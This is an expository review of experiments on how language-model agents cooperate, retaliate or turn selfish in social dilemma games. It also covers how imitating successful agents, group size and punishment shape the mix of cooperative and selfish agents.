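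Selfishness can also do less harm than a model's bad habit. Before the last round, the Qwen agent has 22 units left and five partners who will each pay 2. If it also pays 2, it keeps 20 units for certain. If it doesn't, the group misses the target, and the agent's expected payoff is 22 units times the chance that no catastrophe occurs. This comes to 19.8 units at a 10% risk of catastrophe, 11 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. A selfish player who expected the others to pay would therefore pay at all three levels of risk.

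Huynh and colleagues came close to testing this when they told groups of identical agents that only their own final payoff mattered. When the risk was 90%, Claude, Gemini and GPT agents still gave about 20 units each. Qwen agents gave 10.1, and their groups never reached the target.

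## Whether cooperative agents hold firm, retaliate or change sides

A cooperative agent that meets selfish partners can respond in four ways:

- **Persistence:** it keeps cooperating whatever the partners do.
- **Retaliation:** it defects for a while, then cooperates again once the partner does.
- **Conversion:** it takes up selfish play for good, including towards partners who have done it no harm.
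- **Compensation:** it gives more than usual to make up for what others withhold, if the game allows this.

### How to tell the responses apart

A cooperative agent may start cooperating less because it is retaliating against selfish partners or because it has become selfish itself, and a fall in its cooperation rate alone doesn't show which. For example, an agent playing Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In a ten-round match, it cooperates ten times with a partner who always cooperates, but only once with a partner who always defects. Its cooperation rate can drop from 100% to 10% when its partners change, even though it follows the same rule.

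| Response | While the partner defects | When the partner cooperates again | With new, cooperative partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Retaliation | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Conversion | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Compensation | Gives more than usual | Gives its usual amount | Gives its usual amount |

The last column describes a transfer test, in which the researcher moves the agent to a new group and observes how it plays. Observing how the agent responds when its old partner cooperates again is not always enough, because some agents never forgive a partner who has betrayed them but still cooperate with everyone else. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger".

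The result of a transfer test on a language-model agent depends on what the agent remembers. If the researcher clears the agent's record, only the persona and the model's habits remain, so any conversion is lost. If the whole record stays in the prompt, the agent may defect because it expects the new partners to behave like the old ones. A good test keeps the record, tells the agent that its partners are new, and compares it with an agent whose earlier partners were cooperative. The coded strategies of Willis and colleagues are fixed, so they can retaliate but cannot convert.

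*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that retaliated against its partner and then returned to cooperating. Two agents each choose a quantity, and an extra unit changes the first agent's profit at the rate $15 - 2x_1 - x_2$. If the second agent's profit follows the same rule, their joint profit is highest when both choose 3.75, while two selfish agents end up at 5 each. The researchers raised the partner's quantity to 5.625 in round 6, and the agent retaliated by choosing 5. When they cut the partner's quantity to 2.5 in round 7, the agent went back to 3.75. An agent that had turned selfish would have chosen 6.25, the most profitable reply to 2.5.

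In a threshold game, an agent may also stop contributing because the group can no longer reach the target. When their partners gave nothing, the Gemini agents in Huynh and colleagues' study still gave roughly their usual 2 units per round until the target was out of reach. Stopping at that point is neither retaliation nor a change of sides.

Agents that are compensating for their partners should likewise stop contributing once the group needs nothing more. The Qwen agents seemed to compensate for partners who gave nothing, but with partners who always gave the maximum, they still contributed 8.1 units after the group had met its target.

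### Resilient cooperators in groups of five

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested how a cooperative minority and the rest of its group affect each other. They formed groups of five agents running on the same model. In each episode, every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents saw the moves of the current match and an anonymous record of earlier episodes, but never learned whom they were playing.

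Some agents had the persona of a "Resilient Cooperator", and the others had no persona. Under the basic game prompt, a player's goal is to maximise its total score, so an agent without a persona was not necessarily neutral. The researchers compared groups of five agents with zero, two (40%) or five resilient cooperators.

The experiments used both instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests and usually answer directly, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The next table gives two spillovers in percentage points of cooperation. A spillover is a change in the behaviour of agents whose own prompt stays the same. The third column compares agents without a persona in mixed groups with those in groups that have no resilient cooperators. The last column compares resilient cooperators in mixed groups with those in groups made up only of resilient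 cooperators.

| Model | Kind | Agents without a persona | Resilient cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +14.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | Instruction-tuned | −8.9 | −23.5 |

Jung and colleagues found that resilient cooperators raised the cooperation of their reasoning-model companions by 9.0 points on average and lowered that of their instruction-tuned companions by 10.1. The increase came almost entirely from Qwen and DeepSeek, since Olmo hardly changed. The comparison covers only three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned ones, all small and open-weight, so it is too early to attribute the difference to reasoning itself.

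The resilient cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups on every model. This could be mild retaliation, which their persona allows, so it does not prove that their companions converted them. Under this persona, an agent should treat an occasional defection as a mistake, respond to defection with something like a single round of defection, and then try cooperating again.

A simple calculation shows how large a fall this persona could produce on its own. Suppose a resilient cooperator meets a partner who always defects. It cooperates in round 1, retaliates in round 2, tries again in round 3, and so on, which makes five acts of cooperation in ten rounds. In a mixed group, it has one resilient partner and three without a persona. If those three always defected, its cooperation rate would be

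$$\frac{100\% + 3 \times 50\%}{4} = 62.5\%$$

That is a fall of 37.5 points from full cooperation, larger than in any of the five models. Retaliation that the persona allows could therefore explain all of the observed falls, although some cooperative agents could also have become selfish.

Matches are anonymous, so an agent does not know whether its next partner has ever betrayed it, and each match tests whether its behavior carries over from earlier ones. An agent that only retaliates should open a new match by cooperating, while one that has changed sides should open by defecting, more and more often as episodes pass. Average cooperation rates cannot distinguish the two because they mix opening moves with replies to defection. The average timing of the first defection cannot distinguish them either. It came 1.0 round earlier in mixed groups for Qwen's resilient cooperators and 6.5 rounds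 earlier for Gemma's.

### Resilient cooperators among people

Jung and colleagues took the idea from an online experiment in which 94 people played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners over 20 weekdays, about 375 games each. In the first week, most players defected earlier and earlier in the final rounds. But 36 players (38%) consistently cooperated until their partner defected, even though this earned them less than the others. After about a week, cooperation stopped declining, and its overall rate stayed above 84%.

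These people cooperated conditionally. The researchers identified them by their strategy of defecting for the rest of a game once the partner had defected, then cooperating at the start of the next game. Their cooperation with each new partner shows that they retaliated without becoming defectors. Some of the other players did become defectors. One recalled cooperating at first, losing money to partners who cheated at the end, and then starting to defect in the last round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth.

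Simulations in the same study suggested that the other players stopped shifting towards earlier defection because they had learned how many resilient cooperators there were, and met them often enough to make cooperating for most of the game worthwhile. In the simulations, about 10% resilient cooperators were enough to prevent a complete collapse of cooperation. *SODE* uses the same share, 40%, in all its mixed groups, so it cannot show whether language models have a similar threshold.

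The two groups of cooperators also differ in origin. The people in the online experiment chose to be resilient, which the researchers learned from their play. Jung and colleagues wrote resilience into a prompt, including an instruction not to defect near the end. Their experiment tests how such agents affect a group, but not whether a population of language models would contain any.

### Why a loyal agent can encourage exploitation

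An agent that never retaliates has a perfect cooperation rate, but it also makes defection profitable for its partner. With the standard payoffs, a partner in a ten-round match with such an agent earns 30 points by always cooperating and 50 by always defecting. Against Tit-for-Tat, a partner that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, which is 16 fewer than it would earn by always cooperating.

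Jung and colleagues tested retaliation by pairing each model with four programmed opponents, two generous and two extortionate, for 30 rounds. The strongest extortioner opens by defecting. After that, it cooperates with 69% probability if both players cooperated in the last round, with 54% probability if only the agent did, and never if the agent defected.

Against an agent that always cooperates, this extortioner settles at a cooperation rate *q* that satisfies

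$$q = 0.692\,q + 0.538\,(1 - q)$$

so *q* is about 0.64. The loyal agent then earns about 1.9 points per round and the extortioner about 3.7. If the agent always defected instead, both would earn 1. Loyalty is therefore the better choice for the agent within this match, but the extortioner earns more than the 3 points per round that it would get from honest mutual cooperation and has no reason to change. If others copy whoever earns most, this kind of loyalty can also help extortion spread.

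The researchers measured retaliation by comparing how often an agent cooperated after mutual cooperation with how often it cooperated after the opponent had exploited it. They also compared its overall cooperation rate against generous opponents with its rate against extortionate ones.

| Model | Drop in cooperation after exploitation | Extra cooperation with generous opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93 points | 53 points |
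| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47 | 33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 9 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 14 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −28 | −12 |

Llama cooperated more after an opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. This may explain the odd effect that resilient cooperators had on Llama agents without a persona. If mutual cooperation makes an agent less likely to cooperate next time, cooperative companions will lower its cooperation. This explanation does not work for Gemma, which cooperated somewhat less after exploitation. Gemma agents may have taken advantage of their reliable companions, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

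Qwen retaliated almost every time, but some of its defections were unrelated to punishment. In its written reasoning, it sometimes estimated the probability *p* that the opponent would cooperate, then compared the expected payoff of cooperating, 3*p*, with that of defecting, 4*p* + 1. Defecting always has the higher payoff in this comparison, but the calculation leaves out how defecting now can change the opponent's behaviour in later rounds.

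Adding one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total, raised Qwen's extra cooperation with generous opponents from 53 to 80 points. Qwen still retaliated against exploitation. The same reminder did not make Llama more responsive to its opponents. An agent that defects because it looks only one round ahead may therefore return to cooperation after a small prompt change, so its defection is poor evidence that selfish partners have converted it.

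### Which personas exploit their partner

The Split or Steal game by Leon and colleagues shows which personas exploit their partners and which are exploited. Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and in fewer than 11% one player stole while the other split.

Agents with analytical and self-interested personas stole most often from a partner who split. The partner also stole slightly more often from them when they split. Agents with anxious, vengeful or desperate personas showed a similar pattern at lower rates. One-sided stealing was rarest, in both directions, among agents with prosocial and principled personas. Every persona played against the same partner, so the experiment does not show how a selfish persona would treat a prosocial one.

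Cooperative personas were therefore not easy to exploit in this game, probably because the partner tended strongly to split unless provoked. It had no instruction to exploit anyone, and a persona that never steals gives it nothing to avenge. The conversations before each choice fit this explanation. Talk of vengeance was most common when both players stole, while agents that stole from a splitting partner more often talked about money or practical circumstances.

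Leon and colleagues also tried to identify retaliation and forgiveness in the sequence of moves. Their retaliation rate is the share of the partner's steals that the agent answered by stealing in the next round, and their forgiveness rate is the share it answered by splitting. The two rates always add up to 1, so the forgiveness rate adds no information. Neither rate measures whether an agent that retaliated went back to splitting once its partner did.

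The rule for recognising grim trigger also has a flaw. It requires that the agent opened with a split and that, after one of the partner's steals, it stole in every remaining round. If the partner steals in the last round, no rounds remain, so the second condition is met automatically. The rule would then label an agent grim trigger even if it had forgiven every earlier steal, as long as it had stolen at least once. Some Gemma sessions received this label, which is therefore weak evidence that those agents held lasting grudges.

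### Free-riding without selfish companions

Cooperation can also be low because of the model itself, so an experimenter needs a comparison group without selfish personas. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, chose how many to contribute, and received an equal share of the total contributions multiplied by 1.6. It also chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group where they could not. The prompts gave the agents no persona and no goal.

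| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than the other models, and o1-mini and o1-preview agents free-rode (contributed at most 5 tokens) in more than half of cases. If a researcher had placed a selfish agent among them, their low contributions could easily have looked like contagion.

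Raising the reasoning setting of o3-mini increased its average contribution from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, so the results do not show that more reasoning always leads to less cooperation. At the highest setting, about two thirds of its agents contributed at least 15 tokens, but almost a third contributed 5 or fewer. The other models in the comparison also differ from the reasoning models in training and size, so reasoning is only one possible cause of the gap between them.

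These are older models, but more recent ones can also be uncooperative. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that might sustain cooperation, reports that modern models consistently defect by default in all of its social dilemmas, usually every time.

The opposite habit, contributing even when there is no risk to avert, can depend strongly on the prompt. In the zero-risk games of Huynh and colleagues, Claude agents gave 18.0 units each and Gemini agents 19.9 under a neutrally worded prompt, but 0.3 and 1.4 when the prompt added that only their own final payoff mattered. All six agents in a group used the same model and prompt, so the drop occurred without a selfish minority.

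### Altruists who always give everything

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a transfer test with altruistic companions instead of selfish ones. They tested whether agents that had played with unconditional altruists would stay more cooperative among strangers.

The altruists, called anchoring agents, were simple programs that contributed all their wealth in every round. They joined groups of ten in a public goods game of ten rounds, in which the group tripled all contributions and shared them equally. The other members ran on one of three models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The experiment varied four things:

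- the model
- the number of anchoring agents (none, one or two)
- whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the average
- whether the prompt said that the game would last ten rounds or continue indefinitely

Three runs of each of the 36 combinations produced 108 games.

Without anchoring agents, members typically started by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and in the baseline their contributions fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One anchoring agent almost cancelled this decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points per round. Showing individual contributions helped about as much as one anchoring agent.

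The researchers then tried to find out why. In each round, an agent predicted the average contribution of the others. With *c* for the agent's own contribution, *E* for its prediction and *A* for the others' actual average, they split the contribution into three parts:

$$c = A + (E - A) + (c - E)$$

The second part is the agent's error about the others, and the third is how much more or less it gives than it expects them to give. With two anchoring agents, the second part fell by 5.0 percentage points. Hu and colleagues estimate that anchoring agents also lowered the third by 4.1 points. They conclude that the agents were sceptical of the altruism around them and took advantage of it.

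However, anchoring agents can lower both parts even if no agent changes its contributions. Suppose every language-model agent always contributes 50%. Without anchoring agents, the others' average is 50%. With two anchoring agents, each language-model agent is grouped with seven agents that give 50% and two that give 100%, so the others' average is 61%. An agent that predicts 56% and still contributes 50% has a prediction error of −5 points and gives 6 points less than it expects of others. These numbers are close to the reported changes, although the agent has become neither more selfish nor more pessimistic.

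The words agents used in their reasoning are no more conclusive. Hu and colleagues counted how often four kinds of words appeared per 100 characters.

| Kind of word | No anchoring agents | Two anchoring agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Self-interest | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Risk | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The researchers interpret the decline in words about risk and self-interest as a sign that agents felt safer and stopped calculating. They interpret the stability of the other two categories as a sign that agents acquired no new values. But the differences are very small in all four rows. The researchers attribute the statistical significance of the change in trust to the large sample, and the same caution should apply to the change in risk, which has almost the same test statistic.

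In the transfer test, each agent played a single round with "9 new strangers" and no anchoring agents, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents that had played with anchoring agents did not contribute significantly more than the others. The language model an agent ran on predicted its behaviour much better than its history did. DeepSeek agents gave about 4.1 of 10 tokens, Gemini agents gave far more, and GPT-4.1 agents gave very little.

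This suggests that the altruists' influence mostly ended with the group. Agents that had played with altruists and agents that had not faced the same strangers, so the single round cannot by itself explain the lack of a difference between them. But the single round may have hidden a difference, because an agent that would cooperate in a longer game has little reason to do so when nobody can reciprocate. The experiment also removed the record of the earlier rounds, and playing does not alter the model, so any lasting norm would have had to be in the summary. A test with the full record and a new repeated game would be more likely to reveal a lasting change.

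GPT-4.1 was a partial exception. Its agents remained more cooperative among strangers if they had played with two anchoring agents and everyone's contributions had been visible. The estimated effect was 2.1 tokens out of 10, based on six groups. The extra cooperation continued after the scrutiny ended, which contradicts Hu and colleagues' discussion, where they interpret it as a display for an audience and write that the agents immediately returned to self-interest. The result could reflect a lasting effect or be a chance finding in a small part of a large experiment.

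Agents sometimes give less when others in their group are generous. When Huynh and colleagues put more of the overpaying Grok agents in a group, most other models contributed less. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent gave 10.5 units beside five Grok agents, compared with about 20 among other Luna agents when the risk was above zero. Claude and Gemini agents also saved money by no longer contributing once the group had met its target, while Qwen agents did not cut back. These results may differ from those of the anchoring experiment partly because only the threshold game makes surplus contributions useless.

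To test whether cooperative agents turn selfish, researchers could replace the anchoring agents with programs that never contribute, then move the remaining members to a new group. Any lasting change should also exceed what an agent's persona already encourages. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), for example, the default, benevolent and malicious personas all begin by telling the agent that it is a competitive game player. A default player that became more competitive beside a malicious one might be following its own prompt more closely.

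### Personalities that change over many games

In most experiments, the persona stays in the prompt throughout the game and repeatedly steers the agent back to its original role. The system by Lin and colleagues also corrects agents that drift too far. Gupta and colleagues found that their fishing agents stayed close to the norm they started with, which they attribute partly to agents being unable to copy one another's strategies. Holding firm was not always an advantage. With smaller models, societies of altruists sometimes harvested so little that their members starved, while selfish societies often survived longer.

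In *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed agents' personas to change. Each of 30 agents started with one of seven descriptions, ranging from selfish to collaborative, and played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner. After each round, an agent had a 5% chance of rewriting its own description in at most ten words. At the end of each generation, the researchers ranked the agents by payoff and replaced the descriptions of the lower half with those of the upper half. They then formed new pairs and repeated the process for up to 50 generations.

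Most populations settled on either almost universal cooperation or almost universal defection. With the GLM-4-Air model and the standard settings, 25 of 50 populations settled on cooperation, 22 on defection and three on neither. With DeepSeek-V3, ten of 16 settled on cooperation, five on defection and one on neither. The cooperation rate was about 95% in populations that settled on cooperation and 5% in those that settled on defection. This was as close to unanimous as the experiment allowed, because the program reversed 5% of all choices at random.

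Agents do not learn selfishness directly from selfish partners, because when an agent rewrites its description, the new version depends only on the old one and not on how its partner has played. But a defecting partner can lower the agent's payoff, and the researchers may then replace the agent's description with that of a more successful player. The population becomes more selfish because selfish descriptions replace cooperative ones, even if no cooperative agent decides to become selfish.

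## What happens to the mix when successful agents are copied

Zeng and colleagues' populations changed because a program replaced the descriptions of low earners. People who use AI assistants could have the same effect by copying one another. Suppose ten people each use an assistant, five with selfish instructions and five with cooperative ones. If the owner of a cooperative assistant notices that a neighbour's selfish one earns more and copies its instructions, the group will have six selfish assistants and four cooperative ones, even though both personas still play as before.

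Copying successful agents, known as payoff-biased imitation, can lower a group's total earnings. In a four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, two free-riders earn 2 units each per round and two contributors earn 1 each. If the contributors copy the free-riders, all four earn 1, so the copiers gain nothing and the original free-riders lose half their income.

### The copying rule

Many researchers model imitation with the Fermi rule. User *i* compares payoffs with one randomly chosen peer *j* and adopts the peer's setup with probability

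$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

The parameter β is the selection strength. At β = 0, users ignore payoffs and copy half the time, and at a very high β, they copy anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less.

With β = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, a user has a 0.525 probability of copying a peer who earns 0.1 more, and a 0.475 probability of copying one who earns 0.1 less. Suppose half of 512 users have selfish agents, which earn 0.1 more than the cooperative ones. On average, 128 users with cooperative agents compare themselves with a peer who has a selfish agent, and 67 of them switch. Another 128 users with selfish agents compare themselves with a peer who has a cooperative agent, and 61 of them switch. The number of selfish agents therefore grows by about six in one generation. If the payoff gap stayed the same, their share would rise from 50% to 90%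 in roughly 45 generations.

The effect of β depends on the payoff scale. If payoffs are raw points and a peer is 3 points ahead, a user with β = 1 copies that peer 95% of the time.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues applied the rule to a population of 512 users, each with one of three models and either a Collective or a Selfish attitude. In each generation, the program formed random groups until every user's agent had played four games of 20 rounds. Users then compared their total payoffs, scaled from 0 to 1, and copied peers under the rule with β = 1. A user who copied a peer took on the peer's model and attitude, and the program drew a new strategy from the set for that combination. Each user also had a 0.25% chance of switching to another model at random and the same chance of switching attitude.

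The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations.

| Players per game | Measure | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Welfare efficiency | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| 4 | Collective share | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| 64 | Welfare efficiency | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| 64 | Collective share | 11% | 9% | 19% |

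In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude dominated every game and welfare collapsed. The 23% welfare score in the collective-risk dilemma is also a collapse, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores about 24%. Random switching keeps reintroducing the Collective attitude, so the 9% to 19% of users who still had it are not evidence that it was advantageous.

Cooperative personas explain only part of the 91% welfare in the common-pool game. The Collective share was 56%, only slightly above the 50% average expected without selection. The choice of model changed more, with about 84% of users ending up with Gemini. These users were split almost evenly between Selfish and Collective agents, but Gemini's groups of four manage the resource well whatever their mix. When the researchers raised β to 4, the Collective share in this game fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94% because 87% of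 users now had a Selfish Gemini agent.

In the public goods game with groups of four, strengthening selection from β = 0.25 to β = 4 lowered welfare from 71% to 49% and the Collective share from 53% to 18%. In groups of 64, welfare was at most 26% in all three games at every selection strength tested.

### Why large groups favour selfish agents

The gain from defecting grows with group size. In a public goods game with *n* players, a contributor gets back 2/*n* of the unit it puts in, so defecting gains an agent 1 − 2/*n* units per round. That is 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

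Scaling the payoffs to between 0 and 1 removes much of this difference, because a single player's possible payoffs also span a wider range in large groups, at 2.94 units per round compared with 2 in small ones. After scaling, the gain from always defecting is 0.25 in groups of four and 0.33 in groups of 64. A contributor would copy such a defector with probability 0.56 in the small group and 0.58 in the large one. The stronger temptation alone therefore cannot explain why the outcomes differ so much.

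The other part of the explanation is group selection. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* describes how selfishness can win within each group while groups with more altruists outperform the rest. Cooperation spreads if the advantage between groups outweighs the disadvantage within them. Willis and colleagues suggest that this happened in their small groups because some of them consisted entirely of Collective agents. When half of the population is Collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being all Collective, compared with about 1 in 18 billion billion for a group of 64.

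To earn more than Selfish agents, Collective agents need to react to their companions, cooperating for longer in good groups than in bad ones. If Collective agents always cooperated and Selfish agents always defected, both would meet the same random mix of companions, and the Selfish agents would earn 1 − 2/*n* more on average, even with some all-Collective groups.

The strict rule that Gemini's Collective strategies resemble, which requires every opponent to cooperate, shows how this works. In an all-Collective group, an agent with this rule earns 40 units over 20 rounds. If any member always defects, cooperation ends after the first round, and the agent finishes only 1 − 2/*n* units behind what it would have earned by defecting. Let *x* be the Collective share of a large population. In groups of four, replacing a defector with a strict cooperator gains 18.5 units if the other three are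 all Collective and loses 0.5 otherwise, so the strict rule earns more on average when

$$18.5\,x^3 > 0.5\,(1 - x^3)$$

This holds when more than 30% of the population is Collective. In groups of 64, the same calculation requires more than 95%.

A more lenient rule does not solve the problem in large groups. If agents keep cooperating as long as half of the group does, one defector among many cooperators rarely changes what the others do. The defector therefore keeps its gain of 0.97 units per round, and users have a reason to copy that agent.

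The results hardly changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four. Willis and colleagues had expected that more games would average out lucky group draws, which could weaken group selection. The lack of change fits the strict-rule example, where the advantage lies in the average payoff and so does not depend on a few lucky users.

Group selection does not always favour more cooperators, which may explain the low share of Collective users in the collective-risk dilemma. *Beneficial laggards*, a theoretical study of threshold public goods games, simulated selection between groups arranged in space. With no selection within groups, cooperation settled at exactly the threshold, because groups with too many cooperators did worse, as did groups with too few. Groups of four in the collective-risk dilemma need only two contributors. Selfish strategies sometimes contribute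 too, so a population with 18% Collective users can still meet the threshold fairly often.

Increasing the group from 4 to 64 players also lowers each player's return on a contributed unit from 0.5 to 0.03, because the multiplier stays at 2. The return affects how often people cooperate even when group size is constant. In *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, pairs of people cooperated in 35% of their decisions when each contributed unit returned 0.60 to the contributor, and in 63% when it returned 0.80. Researchers could separate the effect of group size from that of the return by raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64, which would keep the return at 0.5.

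### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents in pairs

In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral.

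They used a different copying rule, called a Moran process, on a population of 12 players. All players meet in pairs, and the program then picks one player with a probability proportional to its total payoff. A copy of that player replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The process repeats until only one attitude remains, and an attitude that dies out never returns. If all attitudes earned the same, each would take over with a probability equal to its initial share.

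Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The next table shows the percentage of runs in both studies that ended with only aggressive players. The balanced populations started with four players of each attitude, and the others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. With noise, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

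| Model | Balanced | Balanced, noise | Mostly aggressive | Mostly aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected if all earned the same* | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

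Aggressive strategies usually lost. Most of the runs they lost were good for welfare, whether cooperative or neutral strategies won, because neutral strategies behaved much like cooperative ones and nearly always cooperated with them.

The starting mix matters for GPT-4o because its aggressive strategies outscore its cooperative ones only when most other agents are aggressive. Against aggressive opponents, the aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points per round and the cooperative ones 1.55. Against cooperative opponents, the aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 and the cooperative ones 3.00.

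In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, a player's average payoffs against its 11 opponents add up to 21.37 if it is aggressive, 21.38 if it is cooperative and 21.37 if it is neutral. No attitude has an advantage, which is why aggression won 66% of these runs, almost exactly its initial share. In the balanced population, the sum is 22.8 for an aggressive player and 27.2 for a cooperative one.

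Noise removed much of the newer models' resistance to aggression. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive players because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one.

Both studies also tried prompts that asked the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies. In the mostly aggressive population without noise, this raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewritten aggressive strategies cooperated more and provoked less retaliation, so they earned more.

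Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the persistence of cooperation seems to conflict with the selfish populations in the 2026 experiment, and leaves open whether the copying process or the population size is responsible. The number of players per game is a more likely cause. Willis and colleagues didn't change the copying rule or the population of 512, yet welfare collapsed when they moved from groups of 4 to groups of 64. The pairs also played 1,000 rounds rather than 20, which gives players much more time to benefit from retaliating.

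The outcome can also depend on which agents interact. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 GPT-4o agents on networks, where they played repeated prisoner's dilemmas using strategies written as prompts. These strategies were copied and altered over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

### Adding punishment

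Punishment lets larger groups target individual defectors. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested it with a diner's dilemma, in which a group splits the bill equally and each member is tempted to order the expensive meal. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate at two tables of four. Each had one of four strategies in its prompt:

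- **Reluctant cooperators** order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, then cooperate for good.
- **Easy-going cooperators** always order the cheap meal and never punish.
- **Cooperator-punishers** order the cheap meal and punish anyone who doesn't.
- **Moralists** do the same, and also punish those who fail to punish.

Moralists address a weakness of ordinary punishment. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so an easy-going cooperator gets the same benefits as a cooperator-punisher but earns more overall. If users copied the easy-going agents, no agents would be left to restrain defectors.

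After each meal, agents compared payoffs with a random member of the population and used the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that member's strategy. The researchers tested two starting mixes at three punishment costs and ran each combination once, for ten meals.

| Cost to punisher and loss to punished | Start with 2 reluctant cooperators | Start with 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators dominate |
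| 1 and 3 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 1 and 6 | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

Punishment with a stated cost eliminated the reluctant cooperators from both starting mixes. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that when the prompt did not specify penalties, the model chose ones that were too weak.

Chance probably determined whether moralists took over completely. Once everyone orders the cheap meal, moralists and cooperator-punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same, so copying changes their shares at random. With eight agents and one run per condition, even the clearer result is preliminary. Both starting mixes contained at least four agents who would punish defectors, so the experiment does not show whether a few punishers could spread through a population of defectors.

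### Population size and group size

Population size and the number of players in a game may affect selfishness differently, which could explain why two studies seem to contradict each other. The 2026 experiment by Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and found that games with more players favoured selfishness. The imitation analysis by Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each game and varied the population. In their collective-risk game, copying favoured the lowest contributor in a small population and an exact fair-share player in a larger one.

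Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs they had recorded in mixed groups to calculate how imitation would change the mix of the five models. No agents copied each other in the experiment itself. The calculation starts with a population that all uses one model, then adds a single newcomer that uses another. Under the Fermi rule, the newcomer's model eventually either takes over or disappears. From the probability of each takeover, they calculated how much of the time the population would use each model in the long run.

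| Risk of catastrophe | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen, 89% of the time | Qwen, almost always |
| 50% | Qwen, 66% | Gemini, almost always |
| 90% | Qwen, 47% | Gemini, almost always |

In a population of six, all agents play in the same group and face the same chance of catastrophe, so whoever contributes less earns more than the others, even when this makes the whole group fail. At a risk of 90%, a single Qwen agent among five Gemini agents harms itself as well as them, but it still earns 9.5 units to their 9.2, and they are the only agents it can be compared with.

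In a population of 30, most Gemini agents play in groups without the Qwen agent and earn 20 units each. A given Gemini agent has a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with it, so its average payoff is

$$\frac{24}{29} \times 20.0 + \frac{5}{29} \times 9.2 \approx 18.1$$

The Qwen agent still gets 9.5 units because it harms every group it joins, so users have good reason to copy Gemini instead. One extra agent is enough to give Gemini this advantage. In a population of seven, Gemini averages about 11 units and is already the favoured model at this level of risk.

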